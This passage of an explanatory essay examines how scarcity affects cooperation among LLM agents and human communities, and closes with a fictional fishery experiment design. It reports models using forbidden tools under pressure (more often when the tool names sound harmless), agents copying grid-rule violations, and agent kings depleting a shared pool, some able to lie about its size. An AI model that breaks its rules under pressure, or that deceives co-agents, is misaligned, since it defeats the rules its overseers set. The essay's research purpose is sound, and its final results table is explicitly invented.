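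The agent first works without pressure and then receives up to 12 messages of increasing severity. Each scenario runs six times, once for each kind of pressure: time, money, resource deprivation, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, and hints that nobody is watching. For resource deprivation, the messages describe falling processing power, memory and bandwidth, less reliable data, and tools that cost more to use. At the lowest intensity, the agent has 95 to 99 per cent of its processing power. At the highest, it has less than 1 per cent and may have only one tool call left. The agent learns of these shortages through the messages, and it gets 12 turns at every level.

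On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any pressure and 48.2 per cent under resource deprivation. Rates under deprivation ranged from 11.9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 81.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other pressures produced averages between 42.8 per cent (offers of power) and 49.0 per cent (money), so scarcity had a similar effect to the rest.

Misconduct more than doubled under pressure, but the safe tool fails even without pressure. Every correct call returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so it can't fix the problem. It can finish its task only by using the forbidden tool. The 18.6 per cent misconduct rate without pressure therefore already measures how models respond when the safe tool doesn't work.

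The final figure also gives each model many more chances to fail, because a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts. GPT-4o used it in 4.7 per cent of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.1 per cent by the end. Suppose the messages had no effect at all, and GPT-4o had the same 4.7 per cent chance of giving up on the safe tool at each of the 13 levels. It would then use the forbidden tool in

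1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.47,

or about 47 per cent of scenarios, almost exactly what the researchers found.

The messages probably had some effect. About 22 per cent of GPT-4o's failures came at the level of the first message, more than twice the share expected if the chance of failure were constant. But the first message is the mildest, and the model's failures didn't rise steadily as the messages grew harsher. A demand to get on with the task may matter more than how few resources remain. The design resembles a shift test because the same agent goes from no pressure to severe pressure. To isolate the effect of a shortage, it would also need some agents that face the same messages with a safe tool that works, and others that face the same number of errors without messages.

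The effect of the tool's name is much clearer. In one comparison, the researchers renamed a tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" but kept its function and the warnings about its consequences the same. Across all scenarios, harmless names raised the average rate under pressure from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent. The rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent for o4-mini and from 12.2 to 47.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, so some models that seemed to resist pressure had partly been responding to alarming words.

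When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results. They also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and how often it used the forbidden tool. Newer models have overtaken all 12 models tested, so the specific rates are out of date.

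### How one rule-breaker can tip a group

An agent in PropensityBench decides alone, whereas agents in DECIDE-SIM act in a group, and each sees a running total of the group's violations. In one DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B run with scarce power, an agent went to the grid while the battery still held 2 units and drew power from the grid in turn 3. The others briefly tried to negotiate, then used the grid too. In another run of the same model, with plentiful power, an agent also used the grid early, breaking the rules, but the other three proposed a deal, and one offered to share its power if nobody else used the grid.

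The first violation may not have caused the rest. The agents were copies of one model and saw the same empty battery, so they might all have gone to the grid without anyone's example. The grid never runs out, so one agent's tapping doesn't leave less for others, as overfishing does. If the example mattered, it did so by changing what seemed acceptable or by making the others fear falling behind.

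Researchers could test whether seeing another agent's violation affects how agents behave by keeping every agent's battery at the same level and showing the violation to only some of them.

If agents copy one another, scarcity could do more damage in a group than we would expect from tests of single agents. Suppose that each of four agents has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule unprompted in plenty, and a 20 per cent chance in scarcity. If they ignore one another, the expected number of rule-breakers rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Now suppose that once any agent breaks the rule, each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of following. The chance that at least one agent breaks the rule unprompted is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, in plenty and 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, in scarcity, so the expected number of rule-breakers rises from about 0.7 to 2.2. In plenty, most groups would have no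 violations, so an observer could watch several groups without learning how readily the agents copy one another.

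## Institutions that hold cooperation together when resources fall

A group can keep rule-breaking from spreading if the penalty outweighs the gain, or if members who run short can get help without breaking the rules. Institutions that achieve this can make selfish agents act like cooperative ones. When a group stays peaceful through a shortage, an observer may therefore mistake the effect of its rules for a cooperative disposition in its members. But a shortage can also weaken the institutions, or leave the group with rules that no longer suit the resource.

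### Rules that adjust to the resource

The four agents that each took 2 units a round from a stock of 72.4 emptied it in 28 rounds after the growth rate fell from 0.4 to 0.25. If their custom had instead allowed each of them 2.76 per cent of the current stock, they would also have taken 2 units each at 72.4, so the two customs would have looked the same in plenty.

If the agents together take a fraction f of the stock each round, the stock settles where growth equals the harvest:

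rS(1 − S/K) = fS, which gives S = K(1 − f/r).

Here f is about 0.11. When r falls to 0.25, the stock shrinks to about 56 and stays there. Each agent then takes 1.54 units, just under the sustainable maximum of 1.56. The stock survives even though these agents follow their habit as blindly as the others did and care no more about the group. Each agent still gets 23 per cent less than it needs, and the stock would disappear if r fell below 0.11.

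Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described eight features the lasting arrangements tended to share. They had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that fitted local conditions. Most users had a say in changing those rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and rose with repeat offences. The users had cheap ways to settle disputes and a government that respected their right to organise. Where the resource was part of a larger system, they organised in several layers.

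One of her cases is the irrigation communities around Valencia in Spain, which have separate rules for abundance, seasonal low water and extraordinary drought. In an extraordinary drought, the crops that need water most get it first. Because these rules already exist, the farmers don't have to work out a fair way of sharing during a crisis, and nobody has to be the first to give something up.

Ostrom also examined fragile and failed arrangements, which had fewer of the eight features. This comparison makes her evidence stronger than a list of successes. But nobody assigned the rules at random, so communities that already got along may have found it easier to agree on good ones.

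### Monitoring and sanctions

Enforcement has to work when people are poor, and punishing someone usually costs the punisher something. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishing game that includes this cost. In each round an agent catches h, eats a fixed amount c, and can pay γ to impose a penalty of β on another agent. Its savings change by

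h − c − γB − βV,

where B is 1 if it punished someone and V is 1 if someone punished it. An agent whose savings fall below zero starves.

A shortage can leave agents unable to punish overfishers without starving. An agent with savings of 3 that catches 5, eats 4 and spends 2 to punish an overfisher ends the round with 2. If its catch falls to 2, the same punishment leaves it at −1, and it starves.

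Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with simple rule-following agents and switched off punishment at round 15. Cooperation then declined, and the stock ran down faster. This resembles a shift test, but the researchers changed the enforcement, not the resource.

The experiments then used seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, all since surpassed. The stock grew at a rate of either 0.2 or 0.6, and the agents began with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations". Each combination had ten separate runs of up to 50 rounds, so the results compare groups at different growth rates rather than following one group through a fall in growth. A run counted as a collapse once the stock was nearly gone or the first agent starved.

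Altruistic starting norms helped only when the agents could work out how much to limit their fishing. With slow growth, altruistic groups of the three models named above tended to last longer, while groups of the smaller models collapsed early whatever norms they started with. Across all seven models, the starting norms had no significant overall effect (p = 0.106). With fast growth, groups of smaller models often did better when they started selfish, because some altruistic groups fished so little that members starved.

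The researchers also removed parts of the institution for three of the models. In the full game, agents could see how well others were doing and learn from them, and they voted each round on a shared fishing norm.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds before collapse |
|---|---|
| Vote on a norm and learn from others | about 23 (implied by the other averages) |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Learn from others only | 17.6 |
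| Neither | 16.2 |

Voting accounted for most of the benefit. Groups that started selfish and could vote but not learn from others did especially well, lasting an average of 38 rounds. Learning from others added little and may have done harm, since the richest agent in an early round is often the one that overfishes. But GPT-4o lasted only about 17 rounds with voting and no learning from others, so a shared rule doesn't help every model. Agents could punish one another in all four versions, so these figures don't measure the effect of punishment.

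### Help from outside the shortage

Pooling harvests doesn't protect households from a drought that ruins every harvest, but a national government can spread the loss over a much larger area. India's rural employment guarantee does this by offering 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. According to Oxford Research Group's *Development for Peace*, it covers about 70 per cent of the population, costs about 1 per cent of GDP and gives people a right to work enforceable in court. The government introduced it in three phases, starting with 200 of the poorest districts, many in areas with a Maoist insurgency.

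Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, examined whether the scheme changed how violence responds to rain. Before it began, a poor monsoon lowered farm wages and increased insurgent violence. Once it was running, poor rain no longer lowered wages, and the link between rain and violence disappeared. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* reports that 1 per cent less monsoon rain reduces agricultural output by 0.45 per cent and raises participation in the scheme by about 0.46 per cent, so people turn to it when the harvest is bad without any official having to declare a drought. The news site SabrangIndia quotes Fetzer as saying that conflict fell by up to 50 per cent in the districts most dependent on the monsoon.

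This is some of the best human evidence that institutions matter in a shortage, because Fetzer compared how the same districts responded to bad monsoons before and after the rules changed. There is no obvious reason for people's dispositions to have changed at the same time. But violence may have fallen for other reasons, such as better policing, and that could also have weakened the link between attacks and rain, since attacks can't vary much with rainfall in a district that has almost none.

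The scheme's success also depends on how well local government can run it. *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts whose local government could already implement the programme. Where local government was weak, people had the same legal right to work but saw little of the benefit. A nationwide monsoon failure would be a harder test, since demand for work would rise everywhere as the economy shrank.

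Two other studies suggest that the scheme's protection is limited. Sarma, in *Domestic Violence and Workfare*, found that it reduced the effect of bad rainfall on reported domestic violence by 22 per cent. Taraz (2022), in *Public works programs and agricultural risk*, found that the scheme made crop yields more sensitive to low rainfall. Taraz suggests that workers leave the fields for the scheme in dry years and that farmers with a safety net take more risks. Insurance can therefore make a shortage somewhat worse while helping people live through it.

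### Treaties, contracts and mediators

Countries that share a river have no government above them to insure their losses or punish overuse. Giordano, Giordano and Wolf (2005), in *International Resource Conflict and Mitigation*, argued that disputes between states are most likely when nobody has clear rights to the resource, when political change has destroyed the institutions that managed it, or when the resource changes faster than institutions can adapt. If they are right, a sudden drop in a river's flow is more likely to cause a dispute than a flow that has always been low.

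Wolf and colleagues catalogued 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999, about two thirds of them cooperative. That count can't establish that treaties keep the peace, because countries on good terms are more likely to sign them. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) found that water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict between countries on the same river, and that agreements with strong provisions, such as joint monitoring and enforcement, could offset this risk. The same objection applies to their result, though less strongly.

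Many agreements allocate fixed amounts of water. If an upstream country must let 50 units a year flow downstream from a river of 100, and the river falls to 60, it keeps only 10, whereas an equal split would leave each side with 30. The best-known example is the 1922 agreement among the American states along the Colorado River. Negotiators relied on measurements from unusually wet years and promised 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each of two groups of states. Together with the share later promised to Mexico, that is more than the river usually carries, so the reservoirs can now empty even if every party keeps to its legal allocation.

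Software agents can also make agreements, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting them. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The agents played with no mechanism or with one of the following:

- Repetition, in which they met the same partner again.
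- Reputation, in which they met new partners and saw their records.
- Mediation, in which they could let a neutral program choose for them.
- Contracts, in which they agreed on payments that depended on what each player did.

In the table, 0 means that agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100 means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

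| | Average across all models | After users switch to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation | 23 to 32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The models were the same in every game, and they were always told to maximise their own points. Someone who saw only the contract games might have called them cooperative, though they would have seemed selfish in the games without a mechanism.

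A contract can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2, then defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, so a selfish player cooperates. A mediator can have a similar effect by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

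Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism in the table can support full cooperation among selfish players if the players are likely enough to keep playing and, in the case of reputation, can see far enough back in one another's records. But universal defection is also stable, so no one could have predicted from theory alone that contracts would do so much better than reputation. More information made reputation slightly less effective. Agents scored 32 when they saw only their partners' own records and 23 when they also saw the records of their partners' past partners.

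CoopEval did not vary how much there was to share, but contracts may be vulnerable to a shortage. In the example, the payment has to be greater than 1 to deter defection. If a shortage leaves a defector with only 0.5 to hand over, defecting against a cooperator earns 2.5, and the contract no longer deters it. A payment of 2 would also be too small if scarcity raised the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, before the payment, from 3 to 4.5.

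### Who has a say

African farmers and herders who share land by season follow a fixed order, with crops first and animals afterwards. Drought can force herders to break this rule even when they are as willing to cooperate as before.

McGuirk and Nunn (2024), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa*, divided Africa into 7,722 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and compared conflict within each square across the years 1989 to 2018. When rainfall in the territory of a typical neighbouring herding group fell by one standard deviation, the chance of conflict in a square rose by about 24 per cent, from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent. The same fall in the territory of a neighbouring group that did not practise seasonal herding had almost no effect.

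The size of the effect varied with the herders' political power. McGuirk and Nunn scored each ethnic group's position in national politics from 0 (excluded) to 5 (a monopoly of power) and calculated the herders' share of the total. The same loss of rain was associated with a 58 per cent increase in conflict where herders had no power. Where their share was about 30 per cent, the increase was 7 per cent and not statistically significant. A government that includes herders may be more willing to protect their grazing routes or to negotiate when they need to move early.

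McGuirk and Nunn call these estimates "merely correlational", and countries that give herders a share of power may differ in other ways. The measure also counts only the herders' share, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a government treats the other side fairly. The share was highest in Mauritania from 1989, the year of the expulsions described earlier.

McGuirk and Nunn found no sign that agricultural aid weakened the link between drought and conflict. Some aid projects, such as irrigation, can turn grazing land into farmland and leave herders with fewer places to go. Conservation areas seemed to strengthen the link. In one of the two conflict datasets, the same loss of rain raised conflict by about 1 per cent in countries with little protected land and 26 per cent in countries with a lot. The other dataset showed the same pattern less clearly. India's work guarantee, by contrast, paid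 the people whose income the drought had reduced.

Among language-model agents, unequal power can destroy cooperation even when the resource doesn't change. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a pool of 120 dollars for 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to 120, and a pool that fell below 12 was lost. In the basic game, all four were equal and could each take up to 30 per round. In another version, one agent, the boss, moved last and saw what the others had taken. In a third, the boss was replaced by a king, who could also take everything that remained. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

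Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five runs among equals and all five with a boss, but in none with a king. The pool followed the same growth rule in every version, so the study is neither a level comparison nor a shift test. It shows that agents can seem to have learned to manage a shared resource when their success depends on a limit on how much each of them can take.

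A selfish king who planned ahead would not have ruined the pool. Each agent earned a third of a dollar for every dollar it took, plus a quarter of whatever the group left behind. Suppose the three others take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $5 + $15 = $20, and the pool refills. Taking $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything left in the twelfth and last round earns the king $245.

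In the runs that lasted, GPT-4o's kings followed roughly this plan, taking little until the final round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96 per cent of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed almost at once. Yet GPT-4o-mini had chosen a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, so the collapse can't be explained by the model being unable to calculate the limit. Borah's design follows an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker with human participants, who played only once. The human kings had no future rounds to protect, so it's hard to compare how much they took with how much the models took.

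### Testing with and without enforcement

Cooperation rates with and without enforcement should be reported separately. Suppose one agent keeps to its quota in 95 per cent of rounds when overuse brings a fine and in 15 per cent when it doesn't, while another keeps to it in 55 per cent of rounds either way. Both average 55 per cent across the two conditions, but they would behave very differently if a shortage left nobody able to collect the fines. Such dependence on enforcement is realistic, since one version of the model that Zarov and colleagues trained contributed far less when players could not punish one another.

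Willingness to cooperate and skill in using an institution are different qualities, so a model that does well without enforcement may still do poorly with it. In CoopEval, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated when no mechanism rewarded cooperation, doing so about half the time in most of the games. But with mediation it scored 24, against an average of 70, partly because it often failed to delegate to the mediator.

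Results obtained with enforcement depend on both the agents and their rules, so they hold in a shortage only if the monitors, fines and payments keep working. To learn what the agents would do on their own, researchers have to remove the enforcement and make sure the agents know it is gone, because an agent that still expects a fine may behave as well as one that would cooperate without it.

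## Designing a test of cooperation under scarcity

Suppose a fishing cooperative wants copies of one AI model to set the catches of its four boats. The agents have managed the fishery well in good years, and the cooperative needs to know whether they would still do so if the fish bred more slowly. The cooperative and all its results are fictional, but the fishery follows the same rules as the shared stock in the earlier sections. It holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, demand is 2 tonnes per boat each round, and the growth rate can fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

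Official guidance covers only part of what such a test needs. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, mostly covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of propensity and of agents, although the Network says many of the practices also apply to agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also concentrates on benchmarks.

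### State the claim and who benefits

The Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before they run a test. "Cooperation" is too vague to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions were contested.

The cooperative could settle on the claim that, after the growth rate falls to 0.25, groups of agents that have fished in plenty will sustain the stock as often as groups that have fished only in scarcity, and will do so without taking fish from anyone else.

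The last part matters because agents can cooperate at other people's expense. The four agents might agree on a plan that empties the nursery waters of a neighbouring village. If the cooperative looked only at its own boats and stock, it would count this as a success.

### Choose what runs short

Shortages of fish, computing power, money and time create different dilemmas. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone in later rounds. If a shared computing quota refills every morning, an agent that overuses it hurts the others today but not tomorrow, so the test measures sharing but not restraint for the future. Agents can save money or give it away, but they can't hand over time, and an earlier deadline may leave them nothing to share. An evaluator who tests only deadlines therefore can't draw conclusions about scarcity in general.

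Computing power needs particular care because agents also use it to think. If a cut limits their reasoning, they may overuse the resource because they plan badly. Scarcity can also change how much thinking agents do. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, they also reduced the variety on offer, and agents spent 16.5 to 18.5 fewer units of energy per round. The fishing cooperative avoids this problem by cutting the supply of fish but not the agents' reasoning budget.

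### Set the ratio and check that success is possible

With a demand of 8 tonnes, growth rates of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.25 give scarcity ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.28. The two easier levels are controls. If agents empty the fishery at 0.8, where there is enough for everyone, the cause must be the instructions, the rules or the agents' own habits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used abundance this way in their energy experiment. At a ratio of 1, the fishery can meet demand only while the stock stays at 50 tonnes or more, so near that level even a small excess can start a collapse.

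At 1.28, the sustaining benchmark is a catch of 1.56 tonnes per boat. The cooperative also has to check that this catch covers each boat's costs. If each boat needs 1.25 tonnes, the four need 5 tonnes in total and the fishery can supply 6.25, so the agents can avoid both collapse and bankruptcy. The safest check is to run the benchmark through the same program that the agents will face. In Mohammadi and Yavari's battery game, a calculation off by one turn may have made a hopeless situation look survivable.

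An agent may also overfish because it can't do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend testing supporting skills like this separately. The cooperative can give fresh copies of the model the same information and ask them to calculate the largest sustainable catch. It should also let agents resubmit an answer that the program can't read, so that a formatting error isn't mistaken for a selfish choice. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce.

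### Run four arms over two phases

The cooperative randomly assigns groups of four agents to one of four sequences, called arms. Each phase lasts 40 rounds, and agents keep their record of the first phase when the second begins.

| Arm | Growth rate, rounds 1–40 | Growth rate, rounds 41–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty–plenty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scarcity–scarcity | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plenty–scarcity | 0.4 | 0.25 |
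| Scarcity–plenty | 0.25 | 0.4 |

As in the first section, B(x, y) stands for the behaviour of agents that became used to level x and now act at level y. The effect of having learned in plenty is

B(rich, poor) − B(poor, poor),

which is the second-phase difference between plenty–scarcity and scarcity–scarcity. Both arms then face the same shortage with 40 rounds behind them, so any systematic difference must come from what happened in the first phase.

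A plain comparison of rich and poor settings can't reveal this effect, because

B(poor, poor) − B(rich, rich) = [B(rich, poor) − B(rich, rich)] − [B(rich, poor) − B(poor, poor)].

The plain comparison of lasting scarcity with lasting plenty equals the response to the cut minus the effect of having learned in plenty. Suppose 90 per cent of groups sustain the stock in lasting plenty and 70 per cent in lasting scarcity. If 70 per cent of groups that go from plenty to scarcity also sustain it, having learned in plenty makes no difference. If only 40 per cent do, having learned in plenty lowers the share by 30 percentage points. The plain comparison gives the same 20-point gap in both cases.

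The comparison works only if the first phase affects the second solely through what the agents remember. The cooperative therefore restocks every fishery to 72 tonnes at round 41 and clears all savings. Otherwise the scarcity–scarcity groups might start the second phase with fewer fish. The cooperative also keeps groups that emptied their fishery in the first phase, because dropping them would mean comparing all the plenty–scarcity groups with only the more careful scarcity–scarcity groups. At round 41, every group receives a notice stating the stock and the growth rate, even if the growth rate hasn't changed.

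The plenty–scarcity groups still differ from the scarcity–scarcity groups in having just suffered a loss. An extra arm could start at a ratio of 1.1 and then rise to 1.28, so that its agents would experience a smaller loss without ever having had enough.

Pfaff and colleagues used similar reasoning in their canal game. They considered their cleanest comparison to be between groups whose water supply had risen from 20 units to 60 and groups whose supply had fallen from 100 to 60. Both sets of groups had played four rounds and had just seen their supply change. By contrast, all the Colombian water users in *Does Water Scarcity Lead to Overuse?* (2011) started with plentiful water, and the researchers then changed the supply. That design can show how people respond to a change, but not how people who had known only scarcity would have behaved.

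### Separate the wording from the quantity

A message about a shortage can affect agents even when the supply stays the same. In the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, for example, the shortages existed only in the messages. The cooperative can separate these influences by combining two growth rates with two messages in the second phase, after the same plentiful first phase:

| | Neutral message | Alarming message |
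|---|---|---|
| Growth rate stays at 0.4 | Neither changes | Only the wording changes |
| Growth rate falls to 0.25 | Only the quantity changes | Both change |

Both messages state the growth rate and are equally long. The neutral one adds a remark about the weather, while the alarming one adds that fisheries elsewhere on the coast are in crisis. Neither gives the agents false information about their own fishery. If the agents start overfishing after the alarming message while the growth rate is still 0.4, they are reacting to the message rather than to a change in their fishery.

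The agents might behave well in both arms with a neutral message and badly only when a real cut comes with alarming news. To detect this, the cooperative needs to test all four combinations of cut or no cut with a neutral or alarming message. It could also add an arm that leaves the growth rate out of the message, to see whether agents notice from the stock alone that the fish are breeding more slowly.

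### Vary the kind of shortage

The growth rate can drop to 0.25 at once or fall by 0.0075 per round for 20 rounds. The gradual version provides more fish, so groups may do better with it even if they are no more cooperative. The cooperative should therefore compute a separate benchmark for each version.

Losses can be equal or unequal. Reducing the total catch from 8 tonnes to 6.25 means giving up 1.75 tonnes per round. If the cooperative sets quotas, it can take about 0.44 tonnes from each boat, or all 1.75 from one boat, which is then left with 0.25 tonnes and survives only if the others share. Testing only equal losses could make agents look fairer than they are, because nobody would need help. Enforcement matters for similar reasons, so some groups should face fines for exceeding their quota while others know there are none.

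Combining these three choices gives eight versions of the plenty–scarcity arm. With 80 groups in each, the cooperative would need 640 groups. With 20 in each, it would need 160 and could still compare 80 groups that have a sudden cut with 80 that have a gradual one, and make the same comparison for losses and for fines. This smaller design is poor at showing whether fines matter more when losses are unequal, because detecting such an interaction takes four times as many groups as detecting a main effect of the same size.

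To learn whether fines or unequal losses change the effect of learning to cooperate in plenty, the cooperative must vary them in the scarcity–scarcity arm too.

### Measure each kind of conduct separately

A single cooperation score can hide opposite changes, such as more sharing within the group and more harm to outsiders. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite concept separately.

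| Conduct | Measure in the fishery | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Total catch, divided by the largest steady catch that would still save the stock | Praising agents for small catches from an almost empty fishery |
| Sharing | Proportion of requests for help that others meet after a boat's engine fails | Mistaking a lack of need for a lack of generosity |
| Spite | Paying to destroy another boat's income, with no possible gain | Mistaking competition for malice |
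| Harm to outsiders | Fish taken from the village's nursery waters | Counting a joint raid as teamwork |
| Deception | Catch reports that are false in the agent's own favour | Treating honest mistakes as lies |
| Recovery | Rounds until the total catch returns to a sustainable level | Treating a brief excess as a collapse |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a measure that works in one condition may not mean the same thing in another. For example, a catch of 2 tonnes is harmless at a growth rate of 0.4 but harmful at 0.25. The test therefore measures restraint by comparing the catch with what the fishery can sustain.

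An agent that wrecks another's nets might do so out of self-interest rather than spite, since it would then have more fish to catch. To separate the two motives, the cooperative lets agents destroy income but not equipment, and only once, after the last catch. All agents choose at the same time, as in the Namibian destruction game.

Measuring deception in the cooperative requires a private record of each catch and a situation in which agents might gain by lying, such as an appeal for everyone to report overfishing. Honest mistakes should include both overstatements and understatements, so reports that mostly understate an agent's own catch are more suspicious. If another model grades the agents' messages, the Network recommends checking its grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

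A fairness score can be misleading on its own. In the apple game of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, equality fell slightly when players could communicate. The researchers think this was probably because the players kept apples away from the computer-controlled player that harvested without restraint. The lower equality score may therefore have reflected better protection of the trees.

### Run it long enough

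In the hardest condition of the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that households had to buy 93 to 99 per cent of their grid electricity in the last 12 of the 24 rounds. A 12-round test would have missed nearly all of these purchases. A 20-round test would miss the 28-round collapse described earlier.

Even 40 rounds can be too few to show that a group is overfishing. Suppose each boat takes 1.6 tonnes, slightly more than the sustainable 1.56. About 54 tonnes remain after 40 rounds, but the stock runs out after roughly 140. The cooperative therefore projects the stock forward using each group's average catch from its last ten rounds, and counts the group as sustaining the stock only if the fish would survive another 200 rounds. The agents don't know when the test will end, so they can't plan to take everything in the last round.

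### Count groups, not agents or turns

The four agents in a group respond to one another and share a stock, so their results aren't independent. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, showed how much interaction can change copies of one model. They gave eight copies short private briefs, let them discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds, and then asked them unrelated personality questions.

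Copies that held discussions changed their answers by about 0.18 points more per trait than copies that had the same briefs but no discussion. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing privately showed about three quarters of this extra change. Much of the extra change may therefore come from having a long history rather than from talking to others, which is a reason to give every arm equally long records.

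Zheng and colleagues calculate that treating the eight agents as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. At worst, the eight agents would provide about as much information as four independent ones.

Human groups also develop differently from one another. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports on public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. Contributions generally stayed high for all ten rounds in groups that started with many high contributors, and groups that started with few did not catch up.

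The fishing cooperative's main result is whether a group sustains the stock, which gives one yes or no per group. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent of groups. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the usual approximation for the number of groups per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04 ≈ 79.

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which finds a difference 5 per cent of the time when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. The cooperative therefore needs about 80 groups per arm, or about 90 if it uses Fisher's exact test, which is stricter. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language-model results, includes a similar calculation and can use simulation when the results aren't independent.

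The number of groups needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent takes about 290 groups per arm, while detecting a fall from 80 to 40 per cent takes only about 20. With ten groups per arm, the cooperative would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent. Ten runs per condition were enough for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues because the reserve gaps in scarcity and plenty did not overlap.

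It takes more evidence to show that cooperation holds up than to show that it has fallen sharply. A small study can easily find no significant difference even when a large one exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which require researchers to choose the largest difference they will treat as negligible. The cooperative might accept a fall of up to 10 percentage points. If the true rate is 80 per cent in both arms, the cooperative needs about 200 groups per arm for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a larger fall at the one-sided 5 per cent level.

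With six further measures, at least one is fairly likely to show a difference by chance. The cooperative can name in advance the survival of the stock as its main result and apply Holm's correction to the other six. The correction compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

These calculations concern one model and one fishing story. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. To make a claim about shared resources in general, the cooperative would need to use a variety of stories, for example about forests, wells and computer servers.

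The analysis must allow for the possibility that groups with the same story behave alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these clustered results and for paired comparisons. If every story appears in every arm, the cooperative can compare arms within each story, so a story that is easy for everyone won't distort the result. A claim about language models in general would need tests of many models, no matter how many groups of each model the cooperative tested. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that averaging 20 runs of a model gives one data point for a comparison between models.

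### Check the test on agents whose behaviour is known

Before using real agents, the cooperative can run the test on simple programs. One program takes 2 tonnes per round until it has been through a collapse, and 1.56 from then on. In the scarcity–scarcity arm, groups of this program empty the fishery in the first phase and sustain it in the second. In the plenty–scarcity arm, no collapse has occurred before the shortage, so the groups empty the fishery in the second phase. The test should therefore show the largest possible effect of having learned in plenty. If it doesn't, the program or the analysis contains an error.

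The opposite check is to run the same arm twice with the same model and compare the two batches. Over many repetitions, a test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference about 5 per cent of the time. More frequent differences suggest that the analysis treats dependent observations as independent.

### An invented result

The table shows what the cooperative might find in the second phase, with 80 groups in each arm.

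| Second-phase result (invented) | Plenty–plenty | Scarcity–plenty | Scarcity–scarcity | Plenty–scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that sustained the stock | 78 | 77 | 64 | 48 |
| Average catch per boat in the first ten rounds, in tonnes | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 1.91 |
| Requests for help that others met | 88% | 86% | 71% | 69% |
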